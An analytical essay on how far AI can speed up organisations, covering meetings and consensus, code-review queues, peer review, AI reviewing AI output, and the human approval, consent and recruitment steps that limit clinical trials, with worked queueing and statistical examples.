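The workers had the AI tools of 2023 and 2024, and most had few close colleagues with Copilot. For the median worker, 11.9% of close colleagues had a licence, which usually meant one person. Such a worker could hardly have persuaded the team to replace its weekly meeting with AI summaries. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between workers above and below this median, but even in the upper group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about giving AI to scattered individuals, but very little about teams where everyone has it.

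Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results. This is less of a worry for the finding on meetings, since Microsoft would presumably have preferred Copilot to make them shorter.

The value of meetings can change even when the time spent in them doesn't. If a one-hour meeting settles two questions where it used to settle one, telemetry records no change, but the project may finish weeks earlier. In its guidance for managers who track Copilot's effects, Microsoft (2024) says that more meetings may mean that people are collaborating more, and fewer may mean that they have dropped unnecessary ones.

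Some firms may have done better than the average. Microsoft says elsewhere that time in meetings fell by 16% at one consulting company that used Copilot. It presents this as one of three success stories and often attributes the lack of a significant effect at other companies to low use. Low use may explain the difference, but anyone who checks many companies will find a few large changes by chance.

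### Teams that use more AI

Later surveys cover people with better tools and mostly agree with the experiment's findings on meetings. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than 90% of software developers reported no change in how many meetings they had or how long they spent in them, however often they used AI. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found no significant association between AI adoption in software teams and how often people coordinated, although adoption was associated with less fragmented communication. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration. These surveys are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

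Companies that sell workplace software report much larger changes, in opposite directions. ActivTrak's *2026 state of the workplace* compares 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time on email rose by 104% and on chat and messaging by 145%. Fortune (2026) adds that time rose by at least 27% in every kind of work that ActivTrak tracked. If so, total recorded time also rose by at least 27%, so something besides AI probably changed, such as people's hours or how much of their work the software captured. The Copilot experiment, which could separate such causes from the effect of AI, found that email time fell.

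Supernormal (2026), which sells an AI notetaker, says the time its users spent in meetings fell from 7.6 hours a week in 2024 to 6.0 in 2025. But its press release also reports 489 meetings a year per person, averaging 47 minutes each, which is 7.4 hours a week. The two figures may come from different groups of users, but neither is reliable enough to weigh against the experiment.

AI developers offer an early view of what happens when a whole organisation uses AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The median employee there spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Meetings may have increased for other reasons,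 such as staff growth, and the second figure does not show how long the delays last. Still, this is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts when the work between human steps gets faster.

The time people need to read and answer questions also limits the benefit of adding agents. If 20 agents each send the same person one question an hour, and each question takes three minutes to read and answer, she has no time left for anything else. Better agents would need to ask less often, and she could let them settle more questions without her, but her own pace would still limit how quickly she could settle the rest.

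Individual time savings do not necessarily make an organisation faster. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers by the Work AI Institute, whose sponsor, Glean, sells AI software. Three quarters of the workers reported higher productivity, but only 13% of organisations reported significant business gains. Slow agreement between colleagues could explain part of that gap, but so could the more than six hours a week that workers spent checking AI output, fixing its mistakes and rerunning prompts. None of these figures measures how long decisions took, which would be a more direct test.

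### The consensus bottleneck

*The Consensus Bottleneck*, an essay on the Empiricrafting blog, argues that automating code won't automate the companies that produce it. Much of the work in a large organisation is meetings, which, according to the essay, exist so that people with a stake in a decision can gather the context, judge it and agree on what to do. If AI wrote all of a company's software, people would still have to agree on what the software should do, and on budgets, pay and partnerships.

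The essay gives two reasons why people would stay involved even though AI could in principle judge as well as they do. First, firms serve the wishes of their owners and customers, and until AI can predict those wishes very accurately, it will have to ask. Second, large firms have many people who can veto a plan. As long as these people keep their posts, they have to attend the meetings, read the documents and satisfy themselves that everyone agrees. As a result, code that takes a day to write may take months to reach users.

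The more people who can veto a proposal, the less likely it is to pass the first time. Suppose each veto holder has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal as it stands, independently of the others. The proposal then passes the first time in 73% of cases with three veto holders, but in only 43% with eight. Every refusal means a revision, which people who had already agreed may need to review. AI can prepare the revision in minutes and may predict some of the objections, which would raise each person's chance of accepting, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who have to agree.

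The essay offers no data, and it may overstate how much of a meeting is about deciding. One commenter thought that meetings more often serve to share context, which AI assistants could exchange without anyone attending. If most meeting time is spent sharing context, AI could remove much of it and leave shorter meetings for the decisions. The unchanged meeting hours in the Copilot experiment don't settle this, because so few teams could have tried it.

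### Smaller teams as a way round

According to *The Consensus Bottleneck*, large firms probably won't stop seeking consensus, and new firms designed to need less agreement will probably take over much of their work. These new firms might give managers the right to decide alone, replace many employees with AI agents, or have AI agents stand in for managers in meetings.

AI could reduce the need for communication by making teams smaller. If it allowed five people to do the work of fifty, the number of pairs who might need to talk would fall from 1,225 to 10, even if no conversation became any faster. Brooks proposed something similar for software fifty years ago, with teams of about ten in which one chief programmer, like a surgeon, made the design decisions and the others supported her. If two hundred people were organised this way, only the 20 chief programmers would need to coordinate across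 teams, which would mean 190 pairs instead of 19,900.

There is some evidence that AI is moving work in this direction. A researcher who studied AI use in the workplace told Laura Counts, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, that people had begun doing work that someone else would previously have done. In Becker and Murphy's terms, this weakens the case for a large team of specialists. But the researcher also said this was one way AI intensifies work, and a person who takes on colleagues' tasks may become a bottleneck.

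Relying less on colleagues may also slow teams down later. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. This saves time in the short run, because colleagues are interrupted less and the person with the question doesn't have to wait for an answer. But people who help each other also get to know and trust each other, which probably makes later disagreements quicker to settle. The experiments measured intentions, so the size of this effect in a working team is not yet known.

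A small team also loses some of the benefit of consulting more people. *The Consensus Bottleneck* concedes that wide consultation may produce better decisions, because more people raise more concerns. A firm with one decision-maker will act sooner but probably make some mistakes that a second opinion would have caught. This may be a good trade for a software feature the firm can withdraw the next day, but it is much riskier for a bridge design or a drug trial.

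How much smaller teams speed up the economy depends on whether fast firms can displace slow ones. A start-up can take customers from a slow software company, but nobody can set up a rival to a slow court or drug regulator. Even in open markets, new firms need time to win customers, and established firms may hold contracts, data or licences that keep them in business for years.

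## Review and approval when AI produces more work

Smaller teams need fewer meetings, but other people often still have to check and approve what they produce. If AI lets a team produce more while the number of reviewers stays the same, each piece of work may wait longer for approval.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer. The average time an item spends with her, from its arrival to the end of the review, is

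average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of items she can review in a week and arrivals is the number that come in. Suppose she can review 10. If 5 arrive each week, an item takes 0.2 weeks on average, half of it waiting and half of it review. If 9 arrive, it takes a full week, and nine tenths of that is waiting. Above 10 she falls further and further behind. With 12 arrivals a week the backlog grows by two a week, so after half a year 52 items are waiting and a new one has to wait more than five weeks.

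The formula assumes items arrive at random and review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It gives a long-run average and applies only when arrivals are below capacity. Items wait even then, because the reviewer can't use a quiet Monday to review something that will arrive on Friday. If items came at equal intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a week, nothing would wait until arrivals exceeded 10 a week. The formula also assumes the reviewer never rushes or skips a review when work piles up, which poorly describes many workplaces.

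Faster production can make each item take longer overall. Suppose a team spends one week writing each item and sends the reviewer 4.5 items a week. Review takes 0.18 weeks on average, so an item takes 1.18 weeks from start to approval. AI then halves the writing time, and the team sends 9 items a week. Writing now takes half a week, but review takes a full week on average. The team finishes twice as many items, but the average time from start to approval rises from 1.18 to 1.5 weeks.

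A small increase in capacity greatly reduces review time in a queue this full. If AI helped the reviewer handle 12 items a week instead of 10, review time would fall from a week to a third of a week.

AI assistance can make review times more uneven. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that handles each task either by hand or by checking AI output, and it counts all the human time each task takes, including later corrections. AI lowers the average, but the occasional error that slips through can take very long to fix. Suppose 5 tasks arrive in a 40-hour week, and doing one by hand takes 4 hours on average. With AI, 95% of tasks take one hour and 5% take 40. The average falls to just under 3 hours, but the average time from arrival to completion rises from 8 working hours to about 11 because other tasks wait behind the occasional 40-hour task. At 9 tasks a week, the same AI would shorten the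 average time to completion from 40 hours to about 30. In the model, AI can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing only if checking and expected rework take less human time than doing the task by hand.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software developers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues can review before the change is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to use AI to double their rate of merged pull requests within twelve months. The study's data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

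The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their level in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

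The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, partly because it had more active developers. Only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Measure | Before the mandate | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
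| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The review queue slowed for a while. For pull requests with written human comments, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, then settled around 73. Across all pull requests, the delay eventually fell, mainly because more of them skipped careful human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The company therefore kept up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, which the queue formula doesn't account for.

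It is harder to say whether the missing review mattered. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps the human reviews had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught as much. Damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss outages, undetected bugs and code that becomes harder to maintain. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra output was not just old work cut into smaller pieces, and counting pull requests understates the reviewers' load.

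Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", roughly those who run many agents at once, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so this group often worked without review even before adopting them.

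*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests made by people working with AI closed faster than those made by people alone, and that most closed without explicit review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than comparable ones by the same author. The two results are compatible because pull requests close faster when nobody has to review them.

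### More code and a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, but the number of releases, the packaged versions that people can install, rose by 30%.

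The table shows the effect at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. It leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
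| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human work at the later stages. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This value (θ = −3 in Jones's notation) implies a stronger bottleneck than his benchmark of 0.5. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if people did all the later steps as before.

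Releases rose 20% with agents, which already exceeds that limit. Demirer and colleagues explain that agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests, whereas autocomplete only helps with writing code. The limit therefore rises as AI takes over more stages, as it does in Jones's model. The 0.25 figure is rough because it comes only from the autocomplete results. The model behind it, which its creators call highly stylised, also assumes that every stage has the same elasticity.

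The study's headline numbers are also weaker evidence about review than they appear. Colleagues normally review code after someone opens a pull request, and the gains shrink considerably before that point. With autocomplete, nearly all of the shrinkage comes before it, since pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%. Some of this early drop may reflect wordier code. For the agents, review could help explain the fall from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, but so could testing or a monthly release schedule, since a monthly release counts as one release even if it contains twice as many improvements.

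Weak demand may be another limit. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Apple had reviewed and approved all of these apps before listing them. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three app stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time to find and try them. Faster review would not solve either problem, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

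In Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises companies to move staff and money towards the end of the process, where developers merge, release and maintain software. That makes sense if review is the constraint. But if customers don't want more software, a company would gain more from finding out what they do want.

### Liang's novelty bottleneck

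If AI keeps improving, people may need to spend much less time on each item. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks how the human effort in a task grows as the task gets bigger. He treats a task as E small decisions. A share ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also spend some time checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the work into pieces. Total human effort is

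H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the average costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. A better agent makes the sum in brackets smaller, but the effort still grows in proportion to the task. In one pair of Liang's simulations, where 30% of decisions are novel, a much more capable agent cuts human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. It could not go below 0.3, because the person still has to specify the novel decisions.

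This proportional growth follows from Liang's assumptions that a constant share of decisions needs a person and that each such decision takes a fixed amount of effort. He calls this step "essentially bookkeeping". His simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't test them. Under these assumptions, human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms in the brackets reach zero.

Liang's result about teams also depends on the assumption that people need more time to fit their work together when AI helps each of them produce more. In his example, AI cuts the human work per decision to a tenth. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18 and the elapsed time from 100 units to 55, so the project is only 1.8 times faster. The direction is plausible, but the numbers come from coordination times that Liang chose for illustration.

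The assumption that human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work looks weakest for checking. Liang accepts that automated tests or formal proofs can reduce the effort of human checking to almost nothing for some tasks. Sampling can also keep that effort from growing with the number of items. If a person checks about 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the items are wrong, whether there are ten thousand or a million. This works for labelling photographs, where a few mistakes do little harm, but not for a bridge design, where the one faulty calculation may be among those she did not check.

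Liang says his model is most likely to fail if the agent learns during the task. If an agent picked up the person's preferences as it worked, the share of decisions it had to ask about could keep falling, and human effort would grow far more slowly than the task.

Where his assumptions do hold, the load on reviewers depends on how long each item takes to review and how many items there are. If AI cuts the review time per item to a tenth and people then produce ten times as many items, reviewers are as busy as before.

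### Scientific peer review

Peer review differs from review inside a company because authors and reviewers are largely the same people. Adding researchers to a field therefore also adds reviewers, but AI can increase the number of papers each researcher writes without adding any. Suppose 100 researchers write 50 papers a year and each paper needs three reviews. Each researcher would then have to do an average of 1.5 reviews a year, which takes nine hours at the six hours per review that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. If AI doubles the number of papers, that rises to 18 hours. This is still a small part of a working year, so a shortage of hours is less of a problem than the fact that reviewers are usually unpaid and can say no.

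Submissions to AI research conferences have grown very fast. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track, up from about 13,000 the year before. Nobody knows how much of this growth came from AI-assisted writing, since the field was also attracting more people. A conference has to announce its decisions by a fixed date, so it can't take longer to review the extra papers, as a journal can. The organisers have to find more reviewers, give each one more papers or accept less careful reviews.

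AAAI recruited more reviewers and gave papers an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI review contained no score, and people made the decisions. The AI reviews gave the human reviewers more information but did not reduce the number of papers they had to review.

In another experiment, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues tried to improve peer reviews with AI. They randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews and had an AI system send the reviewers feedback, for example by pointing out vague comments. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, which tended to become longer. The papers' authors probably benefited, but the reviewers had more work to do.

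AI could save reviewers more time by checking references, statistics and code before a paper reaches them, or by helping editors reject hopeless papers early. The queue formula suggests that even a modest reduction in workload could noticeably shorten waits when reviewers are near capacity. But easier screening could also encourage authors to submit more, especially if they can run the same checks and revise until the paper passes.

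### When AI reviews the work of AI

If AI can write ten times as much, it can presumably read the extra work too. An AI reviewer can start at once, and a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. For code with thorough tests, or a mathematical proof that software can verify, this could nearly eliminate the queue for review.

How much AI review reduces errors depends partly on whether the reviewing AI makes the same mistakes as the writing AI. Suppose 10% of items contain an error. A reviewer that catches 90% of errors leaves 1% of items faulty. But if half of the errors are ones that neither system can recognise, and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of items stay faulty. Using a different model for the review may help, though two models trained on similar data can still miss the same errors.

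Many organisations will probably let AI approve routine work and send the rest to people. Suppose 30 items arrive each week for a reviewer who can handle 10, and AI approves three quarters of them on its own. The backlog clears, and the remaining 7.5 items are each finished an average of 0.4 weeks after they arrive. However, the AI will tend to pass on the hardest items. If these take the reviewer 50% longer, she can handle only about 6.7 a week, and the backlog starts growing again.

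A better AI reviewer can supply the skill that a review needs, but some approvals also make a person or organisation responsible for the result. A company can let software approve its own code because the company is responsible to its customers either way, and the company that He and colleagues studied began to do this. But the law may require an engineer to certify a building's design personally, and she could lose her licence if the design is unsafe. AI can find the errors for her, but she has to decide whether its check is reliable enough for her to certify the design.

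A reviewer could sign off on work without looking at it, which would remove the delay and keep the paperwork in order but defeat the purpose of the review. The growing share of software changes approved without comment may be a mild form of this, although an experienced reviewer sometimes has good reason to approve a simple change that way.

People can also take responsibility for a process instead of for each item. A manager might decide which changes AI may approve, inspect a random sample every week and withdraw the permission if too many are faulty. Her workload then grows much more slowly than the number of changes. He et al. recommend part of this approach, advising companies to decide in advance which pull requests can go through without human review and to monitor which code people no longer look at.

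## Patients, consent and approval in clinical trials

A company that wants to test a new medicine in people needs permission from a regulator, an ethics committee, every hospital that takes part and every patient who joins. If the trials succeed, the company then needs the regulator's approval to sell the medicine. AI can help the regulator, committee, hospitals and patients decide, but none of them can give permission on another's behalf.

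### From candidate to approval

Before the first human trial in the United States, the company sends its laboratory results, animal results and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee separately judges whether the risks to participants are acceptable and the consent form is clear. This review takes 50 to 138 days on average, according to Hebenstreit and colleagues. Each hospital must also agree a contract, train staff and prepare its pharmacy. The British government said in 2025 that setting up a trial, including approvals, had taken more than 250 days in 2022. It wanted to cut this to 150 days by March 2026.

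Recruitment is often slower than planned. In 2017, Stephen Walters and colleagues reviewed 151 publicly funded British trials and found that the median trial recruited 0.92 participants per centre per month. Only 56% of the trials reached their final recruitment target. At the median rate, the 47 sites in rentosertib's Phase III trial would need just over seven months to recruit 320 patients, even if every site opened on the same day.

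After treatment and follow-up, the company analyses the results and applies for approval. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* gives 10 to 12 months for a standard FDA review, while The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* gives six to ten months for reviews in general. The ranges differ partly because urgent drugs get a faster review and because the FDA starts timing its review of a new molecule only after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

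| Step | Typical elapsed time | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's permission to start | 30 days in the US | The regulator |
| Ethics review | 50 to 138 days | The committee |
| Whole set-up, including approvals and contracts | Over 250 days in Britain in 2022 | Regulators, committees, hospitals and companies |
| Recruitment and consent | Months, at about one patient per centre per month | Patients and hospital staff, and how rare the disease is |
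| Dosing and follow-up | 52 weeks for rentosertib, years for some diseases | Biology |
| Final review | 6 to 12 months in the US | The regulator |

Once its sites open, a trial like rentosertib's would take roughly seven months for recruitment, 12 for treatment, perhaps three for analysis and writing, and 12 for review. Of these 34 months, 12 depend on the disease and 22 on people and institutions. Halving every human step would cut the total to 23 months, about 1.5 times as fast. Removing those steps entirely would cut it to 12 months, 2.8 times as fast. The recruitment figure is British and the review figure American, and the total leaves out the smaller trials before Phase III.

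### What makes consent valid

A patient's consent is valid if she is able to make the decision, knows the trial's purpose, risks and alternatives, understands them well enough to choose, and is free from pressure. American rules also require researchers to give her enough opportunity to discuss the trial and think about it. She can withdraw at any time, and if the researchers discover a new risk that might change her mind, they have to tell her.

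A hospital can allow researchers to approach its patients, but neither it nor a patient group can consent for all of them at once, because each patient would bear the risk personally and may weigh it differently. One patient may accept a small chance of serious bleeding in return for a possible treatment, while another with the same disease may refuse.

The law makes exceptions to the requirement for a patient's own consent. A relative or other legal representative can decide for an unconscious patient. American rules allow some emergency research without anyone's consent if the researchers meet strict conditions, which include consulting the community beforehand. Ethics committees can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies. None of these exceptions would normally let a company give an experimental drug to a competent adult who hadn't agreed to take it.

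Individual consent does not have to take long. If each conversation lasts an hour, 320 patients require 320 hours, or about seven hours at each of the 47 rentosertib trial sites. Even if three people hear the explanation for every one who joins, each site spends only about 20 hours on it, and the sites can work in parallel. Recruitment takes months mainly because staff have to find people who qualify and are willing to come.

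Many patients consent to trials they don't fully understand. In a 2015 review of 103 studies, Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues found that about three quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw, but only about half understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. A 2004 review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel found that longer one-to-one conversations were the most reliable way to improve understanding. An AI system that answers patients' questions at home could provide more of that conversation, but patients who use it well might take longer to decide.

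### Amodei and Teslo on faster trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepted that bureaucracy delays clinical trials, but thought much of their slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. He wrote that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects. Researchers need huge trials to distinguish such a small benefit from chance, and regulators then face a difficult trade-off. He expected better drugs to move faster, taking about a year from start to finish.

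Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for more efficient trials, disputes this in Asimov Press. She is responding to an interview in which, she says, Amodei speculated that trials would take one year. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes a year, while Amodei says only that trials will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The mix-up matters little because Amodei's essay gives a similar figure.

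Teslo mainly argues that a higher chance of success would not make a trial faster. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials now succeed, but even if AI raised that figure, researchers would still have to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for results in each trial. She also doubts that AI will get close to certainty soon. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Better human data has to come from trials, so slow trials would also slow the improvement of the AI.

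Teslo's distinction is correct, but Amodei's argument depends on a third quantity, the size of a drug's effect. A drug can be almost certain to work and still help so little that only a huge trial can show it. Teslo is right that trials will stay long if AI mainly finds drugs like that, but they could become a lot shorter if it finds drugs with much larger effects.

### Waiting for fractures

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and drugs that help these rats usually help people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet according to Teslo, these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

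Those enrolment figures describe the largest trials better than the typical one. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that the two main trials of romosozumab, approved in 2019, had just over 11,000 participants between them, an average of fewer than 6,000 each. The FDA (2025) says fracture trials last two to five years.

Most of that time is spent waiting for participants to have fractures, and faster responses from officials cannot shorten this wait. Suppose 2% of untreated women have a fracture each year and a trial lasts three years, with half the women taking the drug and half a placebo. A standard statistical formula then gives the number of fractures and participants needed for a 90% chance of detecting the drug's benefit.

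| Share of fractures the drug prevents | Fractures needed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 330 | about 6,500 |
| 50% | 88 | about 1,900 |
| 90% | 8 | about 240 |

This supports Amodei's view. A trial of a drug that prevented 90% of fractures would need less than a twentieth as many people. Alternatively, the company could keep all 6,500 participants and, if the drug worked immediately, see eight fractures in about six weeks. But bone takes time to strengthen, and the formula is rough for so few fractures.

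But a larger benefit does not make side effects easier to find. In the trial with 240 participants, only 120 would take the drug, so a side effect that affects one person in 40 would have about a 5% chance of not appearing at all. A single case would not show that the drug had caused it. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people. Merck abandoned its osteoporosis drug odanacatib after an analysis found a higher risk of stroke, even though the drug had already met its efficacy goals in a programme with more than 16,000 women.

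Regulators have approved very effective drugs quickly before. The first patients took imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in June 1998. In the early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took an adequate dose. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001 after a final review of less than three months, without waiting for Phase III results. Even so, it took almost three years to get from the first patient to approval, roughly three times as long as Amodei's estimate.

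Researchers can also plan to stop a trial early if the results are overwhelming. Teslo acknowledges this in a footnote but does not consider it a general solution. Stopping early can also exaggerate a drug's benefit, because a trial is more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look good. Dirk Bassler and colleagues found in 2010 that trials stopped early for benefit had considerably larger reported effects than similar trials that were not stopped early.

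One reader's reply to Teslo on Asimov Press argues that if a drug for a chronic disease made every patient perfectly healthy within months, nobody would need a 15-year study to see that it worked. This seems right for diseases where recovery is quick and obvious, but people who take a drug to prevent fractures or slow ageing may look no different a few months later. Regulators will also still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that they require a randomised human trial whenever nothing else can settle the uncertainty, and that they check the AI models used to support approval against real patients' outcomes.

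### Using bone scans in place of fractures

Another way to shorten a trial is to measure something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that predicts how patients will fare, as blood pressure helps predict strokes. In December 2025, the FDA agreed that companies could use the change in hip bone density after 24 months instead of fractures in Phase III osteoporosis trials.

Doctors had measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it. Yet SABRE, the academic project that made the case to the FDA, took 12 years. Starting in 2013, the academics spent about five years finding, negotiating for and combining data from 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants. According to IFP, companies were generally willing to share, but many datasets had changed owners through licensing deals or mergers, and transfers were slow, often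 because the two sides had to negotiate legal requirements. The FDA's process then took seven more years.

AI might have shortened part of SABRE's work. The project had only about $2 million over more than a decade, and one of its leaders, Dennis Black, said that more staff would have sped up the data work. AI could now trace datasets, draft agreements and convert files to one format. The companies would still have to agree to release the data, and the FDA would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The FDA had reason to be careful, because in an earlier trial fluoride had made bone denser but more brittle, and had not reduced fractures.

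IFP estimates that trials based on bone density would need 500 to 1,000 participants, take less than 18 months and cost less than $100 million. Eighteen months looks too short, because the measurement the FDA accepted takes 24 months. *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference between groups at 24 months. With recruitment, a trial would therefore last more than two years. That would be less than 2.5 times as fast as a five-year fracture trial, and it would save no time compared with a two-year one.

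The saving in participants is much larger, and could let small companies run trials they could not afford before. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises research and development investment by 7% to 23%. But smaller trials will miss more side effects. In a trial where 500 of 1,000 participants take the drug, researchers could easily miss a modest increase in strokes.

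### What AI has sped up so far

The best evidence on AI and recruitment comes from a randomised trial that Ozan Unlu and colleagues published in 2025. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, was recruiting patients for a heart-failure study. For half of nearly 4,500 potential participants, an AI system searched the medical records and staff checked its findings. For the other half, staff searched the records themselves. The AI-assisted search identified 458 eligible patients, compared with 284 for the manual search, and 35 patients joined the study, compared with 19.

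Enrolment was therefore about 1.8 times as fast. In both groups, only around 7% of eligible patients had joined by the end, so AI found more people to ask but did not noticeably change the share who joined. If the same gain applied to the 34-month timetable above, recruitment would fall from about seven months to four, and the whole process would be about 1.1 times as fast. The gain could be smaller for a rare disease, where a hospital may already know most of its patients.

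Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported in 2024 that their system TrialGPT cut the time clinicians spent screening patients by about 40%. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei described work with Novo Nordisk on clinical study reports, the long documents that set out a trial's results. Anthropic, which sells the model used, says drafting time fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. People still have to check the report, but if later steps have to wait for the draft, this could save a couple of months.

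There is much less evidence on consent and ethics review. Studies of AI and consent have mostly tested whether it can make forms easier to read. Easier forms may improve understanding, but these studies provide little evidence on how soon patients decide. An ethics committee could use AI to find missing documents before it meets, which would avoid some rounds of correction. But if the committee meets once a month, a complete application can still wait several weeks. Nobody seems to have run a good trial of AI's effect on the time to ethics approval.

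Regulators have also started to use AI. TechTarget's *FDA voucher program expedites high-need drug approvals* reports that the FDA planned to give all its centres an AI assistant named Elsa by the end of June 2025. An FDA scientist who tried AI in a pilot said it let him do review tasks in minutes that used to take three days. But in July 2025, CNN reported that staff had seen Elsa invent studies. Neither report shows whether whole reviews became faster.

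The FDA may need help with reviews, since *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. If AI produces more good drug candidates, the queue for review could grow even as each review takes less work. Amodei told Patel that he worried the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and argued that regulators should simplify a process designed for drugs that barely work.

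### Covid-19 vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies and regulators made trials far faster without the AI systems available today. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use nine months later, on 18 December. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July and enrolled about 44,000 people in under four months. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December and the FDA followed on 11 December.

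Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines overlapped trial phases that they would normally have run one after another, and regulators examined data as it arrived. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed much of the financial risk of moving early. The speed of the trials also depended on the virus spreading quickly. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases of Covid-19, eight of them in the vaccine group. A trial of an equally effective vaccine against a rare disease could take years to reach 170 cases.

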